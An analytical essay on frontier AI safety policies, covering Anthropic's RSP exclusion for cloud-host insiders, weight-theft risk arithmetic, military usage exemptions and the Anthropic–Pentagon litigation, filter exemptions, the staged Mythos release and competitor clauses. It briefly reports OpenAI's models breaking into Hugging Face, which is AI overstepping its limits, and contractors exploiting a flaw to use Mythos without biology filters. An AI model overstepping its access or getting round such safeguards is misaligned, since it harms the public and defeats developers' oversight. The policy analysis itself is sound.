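In its RSP, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Yet Claude's weights were running in ordinary data centres that belonged to those companies. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at a host ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have physical access to the machines and would probably succeed, so Anthropic was not "highly protected" against it. He objected that Anthropic promised more in its written policy than it was doing, and he wanted people to know how far they could rely on the policy. He did not think that using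 these hosts was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered differently, writing that the threat Habryka described was out of scope and that the May 2025 change made this clear. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to the May change too.

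Clinton said that hosts get no exception, while Karnofsky said that the policy did not cover this kind of attack by a host. The two replies are hard to combine into one reassurance, and Karnofsky himself treated them as separate points.

Habryka answered that an "insider" was someone who worked at Anthropic. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and none thought the word covered a cloud provider's staff. He guessed that the exclusion applied to 50 to 100 people if limited to Anthropic, but to 2,000 or 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud providers with access to the machines.

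Karnofsky did not accept the larger number. He said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, most of whom he believed worked at Anthropic. He also said he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process weights.

This narrowed the exclusion considerably. Karnofsky agreed that a host's technician who could reach the machines but had no permission to handle the weights still counted as an attacker the policy had to stop. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but that the judgement was not his to make and he had not followed every detail of how the company vetted its partners' security.

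By then the disagreement was mostly about the hosts' defences, and the public evidence on those is incomplete. In the hosts' favour, Amazon designed its Nitro cloud system so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that resisting an employee is different from resisting someone with unlimited access to the hardware. He cited an Anthropic paper describing the protections data centres would need against such access, most of which were not yet standard.

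An independent review of this kind is good evidence about the risk from a rogue employee, but much weaker evidence about the risk Habryka describes, in which the people who own and run the system use it against a customer.

### Whether an insider can work for another company

Security specialists often count contractors and suppliers as insiders if they have authorized access. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to support his reading. Counting them as insiders also makes practical sense because a company has to defend against anyone it has given access, employee or not, and it usually tries to keep that group small and well vetted.

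The RSP's wording supports Habryka's reading. The exclusion was in a footnote to "internal employees", and the changelog justified it by citing the small number of "employees" who could steal the weights. A separate clause covered partners' premises, and that was the obvious place to exclude executives at three of the world's largest technology companies if Anthropic had meant to.

Even if "insider" were defined broadly, a team that takes the weights on the orders of a rival's executive would also be a corporate espionage team, which the policy expressly put in scope. The policy had no rule for people who fell into both groups. If the insider exclusion prevailed, the promise about corporate spies would not cover those with the best access.

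Anthropic might have done better to rely on the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with a state's resources. Habryka considered and rejected this, because a host would not need a new kind of attack and because far more than ten organizations would qualify if Amazon and Google did. But the clause excluded groups "capable of" such attacks, whether or not they used one, and Google and Microsoft employ some of the world's best people at finding software flaws. Anthropic's reason for the clause also applies to them, since a company with its own advanced models gains little extra ability to do harm from Claude. The number ten is still a problem, and it would be odd to hide the three main hosts in a category that seems to have been written for elite hackers.

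Under version 2.1 of the policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would settle such arguments where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", and Anthropic would aim for clearer wording in the next update. The company therefore decided whether there was an exception that would benefit its own business partners. Japan's government was in much the same position with the word "introduction", though it kept its ally's interpretation secret for decades, while Anthropic's staff argued in public about how to interpret the policy.

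The exclusion did not necessarily matter much for safety. Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a cloud company that secretly copied Claude would be unlikely to pass it on to them. The copying would also be a serious crime against a customer, and if the company were caught, its executives would face prison and its cloud business would be ruined. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three hosts would think an attempt worthwhile within a year, while others in the discussion thought the chance was close to zero.

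Karnofsky's defence is persuasive about weapons. It is weaker about AI research, which ASL-3 security was also meant to cover, because a rival developer that stole a model could use it to speed up its own work. Karnofsky acknowledged that theft by a host could matter more as models become more capable.

Habryka had the better case on the text alone. He also claimed that Anthropic was in breach, but that depends on how secure the cloud providers' machines are against the providers themselves, and he acknowledged that he could not prove it.

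### Hosts in version 3 and the risk reports

Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the point or revise it. He had also come to think the RSP's level of detail was a mistake. Anthropic removed that detail when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

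The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, has no list of attackers for ASL-3, no insider footnote and no clause on partners' environments. Anthropic writes that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

Some of the old promise remains. Williams and Freund count the ASL-3 protections, including the security controls, among the things Anthropic still commits to whatever its competitors do. The policy lets the specifics change as long as the protections stay at least as robust. It no longer contains the sentence that imposed a duty to protect weights on a partner's machines, though one could argue that the commitment to ASL-3 protections carries that duty over. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships,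 for consistency with the policy.

In the rewrite, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect models that could automate AI research with security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Developers would defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. The rewrite newly suggests that companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". A host that also develops models could therefore be exempted if it accepted the same rules as its customer, which would be much safer than exempting it because it is a useful partner. However, this is only a recommendation, and no such regime exists yet.

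Anthropic recommends protecting the same models even against malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. This would bring the people whom the 2025 footnote excluded back into scope, but in a part of the policy that the company does not commit to follow unilaterally.

Much of the detail about security has moved to the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, runs to more than a hundred pages, about two of which are an appendix on the security of model weights. The descriptions in these reports are partly binding, because Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with them or track and report the differences.

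Anthropic may still keep hosting arrangements out of public view, because its policy allows redactions for several reasons, including contractual obligations to third parties. The company must disclose that it has redacted something. Outside reviewers get a nearly complete copy, but the policy requires this review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers models that could automate AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one.

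Partners' staff are a practical concern, as an incident in the August 2026 Risk Report shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

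Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the firms were not hosts, so the incident is weak evidence about the security of Amazon's or Google's data centres. But the people involved worked for other companies, and Anthropic had not noticed them during the several weeks the route was open.

### How the risk adds up

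Suppose that each company holding the weights has some chance of leaking them in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. The weights stay safe only if every holder keeps them safe. With *n* holders whose chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of theft is 1 percent at the developer and 2 percent at each of three hosts, the total chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98³, or about 6.8 percent. A developer that reported only its own 1 percent would describe its own defences accurately but understate the risk to the weights almost sevenfold.

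The developer can also do little about this by working on its own security:

| Change | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 percent |
| Developer halves its own risk | 6.4 percent |
| Developer removes its own risk entirely | 5.9 percent |
| Each host halves its risk | 3.9 percent |
| Developer adds a fourth host at 2 percent | 8.7 percent |

The assumption of independence is probably false. The hosts may run the same flawed software, or a thief may steal a credential from the developer that works at every host. Leaks then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one leak if the individual chances stay the same. In the extreme case, that chance falls to 2 percent, the largest of the individual chances. Leaks may also rarely coincide, because a thief who has taken the weights from one host has no reason to steal them from another. The chance of at least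 one leak then approaches the sum of the individual chances, 7 percent.

With these numbers, the chance of at least one leak is between 2 and 7 percent, however the leaks are related. Even 2 percent is twice the developer's own figure. The individual chances are much less certain than the formula, because outsiders have no good way to estimate them, and a host's chance of a leak may change quickly if a model becomes valuable enough to steal.

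Part of each host's 2 percent comes from its own people. An exclusion for hosts' insiders takes that part out of the pledge, which makes it easier for the developer to comply but leaves the weights just as likely to leak.

### Sixteen companies and the White House pledge

Most large developers make some promise about their model weights. Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House pledges is the broadest test of such promises. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

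The pledge on weight security required a company to keep its model weights in a suitably secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to people whose jobs required it. The average score is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and introduction but 23 percent in its results section. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has a score of zero in the introduction and 100 percent in the detailed scores. With either figure, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments.

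OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three parts, and Amazon and Google each met one. The researchers found no adequate public evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft ran an insider-threat programme for model weights. They credited Anthropic with one, based on documents it had published by the end of 2024. Five months later, Anthropic excluded its most privileged insiders from ASL-3.

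These scores do not show that the hosts are careless. Large cloud companies watch their staff closely for many reasons, and the study assessed them as developers of their own models, not as hosts of other companies' models. The researchers also accept that publishing too much about security can weaken it. But every part of the pledge was publicly documented by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal more than they do. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic last updated the page in July (Anthropic, 2026).

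Wang and colleagues' most relevant advice for hosting is to write commitments for a particular company or role in the supply chain. The White House did this in its 2024 pledges on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Its 2023 pledge asked essentially the same of every signatory, although some built models, some mainly sold other companies' models and some did both. Amazon and Anthropic took on the same duty to protect weights, and Amazon had no separate duty for the weights it holds on Anthropic's behalf.

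## Exemptions for governments, allies and trusted customers in AI usage rules

Customers decide how to use a model stored by a cloud provider, but developers restrict them through usage policies, which list forbidden uses such as designing weapons or tracking people without their consent. The policy is part of the contract, so a developer can agree on different terms with one customer and leave the published rule unchanged for everyone else. A published ban may therefore not apply to the developer's most powerful customer.

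How well a developer can enforce its policy depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, it can look for forbidden requests, close accounts, and use classifier guards, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If the developer has published the weights, users can run the model on their own machines and ignore the policy without the developer noticing.

### Meta opens Llama to the military

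Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. From July 2023 the acceptable use policy barred people from using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national-security agencies and the companies that work for them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft. It extended the exception to close allies, and then to more of them:

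| Date | Who could use Llama for military or intelligence work |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Nobody |
| November 2024 | US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, and similar agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand |
| September 2025 | Also France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union |

Meta specified who could use the models but said much less about what they could use them for. Its examples ranged from reading aircraft maintenance records to planning operations and finding an adversary's weaknesses. The exception had no end date, and Meta did not promise to report how the agencies used it.

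Meta argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if they built on American open models before China set the standard. It also had the practical argument that the ban was stopping American contractors, who obey their licences, but not Chinese military researchers. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta called this unauthorized, but it could not take the weights back.

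This is a good argument against relying on a licence to keep published weights out of military hands, but a weaker one for the exception, because allied armies can do much more with a model when its developer and large contractors help them. The ban still applies to many countries, but Meta has now exempted most of the military customers it was likely to work with.

### Anthropic's rules for government customers

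Anthropic took a more gradual approach. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

By January 2026, the exception had grown, and the policy for companies supplying Claude to the Defense Department also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

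Anthropic could not enforce even these two limits, which were purely contractual, and had to trust the department to observe them. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that ran on partners' platforms. Anthropic had no access to the department's prompts or to the risk scores the system gave them, and the monitoring could not block anything.

At first, neither side seemed to mind. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

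### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the last two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

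The department believed that the military, not a vendor, decides how to fight within the law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The best version of this argument, in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage, and that voters cannot hold a vendor to account.

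The two sides also argued about exceptions to Anthropic's two lines. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could ask for permission to cross one of them, but would have to call the company in real time. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

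If Michael's account of the meeting is right, Anthropic made its position harder to defend by offering to consider exceptions case by case. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, but not around a phone call with an unknown outcome. The department objected to Anthropic deciding each case itself.

The distrust also grew because Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) attributes this account to media reports in the court record. Michael wrote that such questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

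On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept the department's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude endangers the armed forces, while compelling its supply implies that they need it.

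Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The company received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

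### What other developers accepted

Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply it. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes and said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

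The weapons clause adds little to the rules the department already has to follow. The department can also change its own policy, and the contractual limit might then change with it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, but he pointed to a real difference. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

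By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in its classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. Hegseth's January order applied to any AI services contract, so these companies faced the same term. He had told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

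### Two courts and two designations

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

The California case concerned a 2010 law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked Anthropic's designation as such a risk in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before the designation and gone beyond what the law allows.

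Her reasoning relied heavily on how little evidence the government had. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

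The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. On 25 September, the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic.

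The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the definition as requiring no bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote. He accepted that Anthropic may have no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever.

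He also disagreed with Lin about why the department had acted. He thought it excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of Anthropic's public advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception and subversion, but Anthropic had openly told its customer what it would not permit. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

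Henderson's reading seems better on this point. A written limit that both parties can see is the opposite of a hidden function, and the department can decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The majority's concern about future versions is more serious, but it applies to every developer, because they all train new models whose behavior they can't fully predict.

### The position in late 2026

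Anthropic's California victory did not make the department a customer again. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the second designation in force, and Lin had never required the department to buy Claude. After the first rulings in April, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. This is still roughly true, because Lin also set aside Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

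The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. This took longer than planned because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the BBC. One of these systems was Maven, the data platform that Palantir runs for the military.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was also open in October (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

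Congress may change the law before the courts finish. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill contained language over the summer that would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

### What the refusal achieved

Like New Zealand in 1985, Anthropic refused a powerful partner's demand for an exception to its rule and lost much of the relationship. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The actual loss is probably smaller than Anthropic feared, because the ban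 on all dealings with defence contractors did not last.

New Zealand's refusal achieved more than Anthropic's. New Zealand controlled every port in the country, so refusing the ships kept nuclear weapons out. Anthropic controls only Claude, so the military can use another company's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons if the law and that company's contract allow it. Anthropic's refusal kept it from taking part in these uses but probably did little to prevent them. It may also have left the department with fewer contractual limits than in 2025, when Anthropic's two bans applied to its main classified AI system.

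The dispute did bring the issue to public attention. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, and Congress took up the use of the designation. Neither would have been likely if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

A developer may still be able to refuse a government. Anthropic asked for something modest and, at least on Lin's reading, faced an administration that wanted to make an example of it. It also kept growing without the Pentagon's business, which a smaller company might not have managed. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier for everyone else. Until a higher court changes it, an American developer that supplies the military risks exclusion from defence work if it enforces its own limits.

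### Users who get past the filters

Some exemptions switch off a technical safeguard instead of waiving a contractual ban, usually because filters cannot distinguish a scientist from a terrorist when both ask the same question. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic in court, although nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

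When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, its RSP allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards. The company had to set criteria for choosing these users and show that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The suggested controls included vetting the users, securing and monitoring their access, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

These terms are stricter than Meta's exception for Llama because Anthropic had to replace the missing safeguard with something equally good. They are weak, though, in letting Anthropic itself judge whether the replacement was good enough. The clause also did not require Anthropic to publish how many users were exempt. That number matters because a filter that stops nearly every dangerous request from the public does not stop any from users who are exempt from it.

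An exemption can cover a large amount of use. According to The Next Web's report on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, 133 million contractor chats took place with the biology filters off. Most probably had nothing to do with dangerous biology, but nobody could have read them all to check.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organizations access for defensive cybersecurity work through a programme called Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026.

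The circle widened in stages:

- The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.
- Anthropic also admitted about forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software.
- It had briefed senior officials at several government agencies before the launch, and later gave government partners access.
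- General access followed in June 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. Yet the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its supply chain. On 17 April, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about collaborating on the model. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software.

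It also suggests that a developer has more bargaining power when a customer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth could replace Claude with other chatbots over several months, but, for a short time, no other supplier had a model with the abilities that made Mythos interesting to the National Security Agency.

The case for giving defenders early access is fairly strong. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with the same model could have found them too, so it made sense to let the companies that maintain the software search first. These partners were also easy to identify and had far more to lose from misuse than an anonymous customer.

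However, flaws also have to be patched once they are found. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found still had no patch. A head start of about two months helps large companies with their own security teams, but volunteers who maintain a small open-source program may need longer, and few of them were in the first group. Anthropic chose the members, and the launch partners included the three companies that host its models.

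The evidence gives less support to the claim that vetted users pose little risk. The data-labelling contractors who got into Mythos Preview were individual workers at outside firms, though nobody has reported that they did serious harm. Vetting an organization provides little information about everyone who can reach its accounts, and each partner that joined before June gave Anthropic another set of people to monitor.

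## Safety pledges that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause lets an AI company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. It is an interoperability exception only in the wider sense, because it serves the company itself, whereas the exemptions for cloud hosts, armed forces and trusted customers serve someone the company deals with.

Competitor clauses can also go further than the military exceptions, because they may let a company do exactly what it had promised not to do once a competitor has done it. Article 21 never lets a party use cluster munitions itself, even when its allies do.

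Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A company may therefore be willing to promise caution only as long as its rivals are cautious too.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause concerns another developer that builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, on four conditions:

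1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful of these to outsiders, because OpenAI would break it by using the clause secretly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change. In the summer of 2026 it moved in the other direction. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after a security breach in which its own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

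The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement, since it decides what counts as rigorous confirmation and how much extra risk is meaningful. The requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's is also less strict than it sounds. Only a developer with worse safeguards can trigger the clause, and the weaker those safeguards are, the further OpenAI may lower its own.

### How far safeguards can fall

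Suppose three labs plan safeguards that score 10, 8 and 3 on some scale, and the first two labs' pledges allow them to drop to one point above their weakest rival. If both do, they fall to 4 and the average falls from 7 to about 3.7, even though the third lab has changed nothing and the other two still have stronger safeguards than it does.

OpenAI's clause would allow weaker safeguards only if they did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether this marginal-risk reasoning justifies weakening them depends on the kind of danger.

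Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If the careless lab's model is just as capable, the other two labs protect few people by staying at 10 and 8, because the attacker would not use their models anyway. The argument fails if the careless lab's model is much less capable, since an attacker might prefer a more capable model with slightly stronger safeguards.

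Accidents work differently, because each lab's model can cause one on its own. As a purely illustrative rule, let each lab's yearly chance of a serious accident be 11 minus its safeguard score, in percent. The three labs start with chances of 1, 3 and 8 percent. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.92 ≈ 11.7 percent.

After the two careful labs drop to 4, their chances rise to 7 percent each, and the total becomes

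1 − 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.92 ≈ 20.4 percent.

Marginal-risk reasoning is thus fairly persuasive for misuse by people who can choose among equally capable models, but it is a poor reason to relax safeguards against a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out a change like the one in this example if OpenAI assesses accidents separately from misuse.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

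Anthropic started with a firmer commitment. Until 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) barred it from training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, even if its rivals went ahead. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough from the danger thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment was complete.

Anthropic's promise always included an exception for the conduct of others, and that exception grew. In September 2023, it covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in such an emergency, in consultation with governments.

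In October 2024, Anthropic put a broader exception in a footnote. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than that developer.

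When Anthropic replaced this policy in 2026, it described the old one as limiting the risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That makes the old promise sound stricter than it was. A footnote in the old policy had allowed for the same situation that the new policy addresses, although as a rare exception.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on many developers. If one of them paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

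Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy. In its announcement, it credited the old policy with several successes, such as better filters for dangerous biology and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it had also hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, and this had mostly not happened. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more capable models were available by the time such studies finished.

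A single company might also be unable to reach the later safety levels. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

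Anthropic divided its safety policy into two parts. One part contains the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. For example, if an AI system could stand in for the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of that system. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing such a system.

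Anthropic reports progress on its own plans. One goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and it describes these goals as targets, "not hard commitments".

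### Who approves a decision based on marginal risk

The rewritten policy requires a fuller Risk Report when the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, by comparing itself with others. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

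The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. This improves on OpenAI's clause, which requires no such approval. However, the approvers are all part of Anthropic's own governance, and the policy does not specify who decides whether a role is major. The policy also does not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its weakest competitor, although its commitment to maintain the ASL-3 protections sets a minimum for the risks they cover.

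Anthropic has had little need so far to argue that other companies are worse, at least on automated research, because it can show that its own risk is low in absolute terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low.

### Three scenarios, and the one they leave out

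Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the old duty to delay. It commits Anthropic to certain actions in three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that meet its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
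| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

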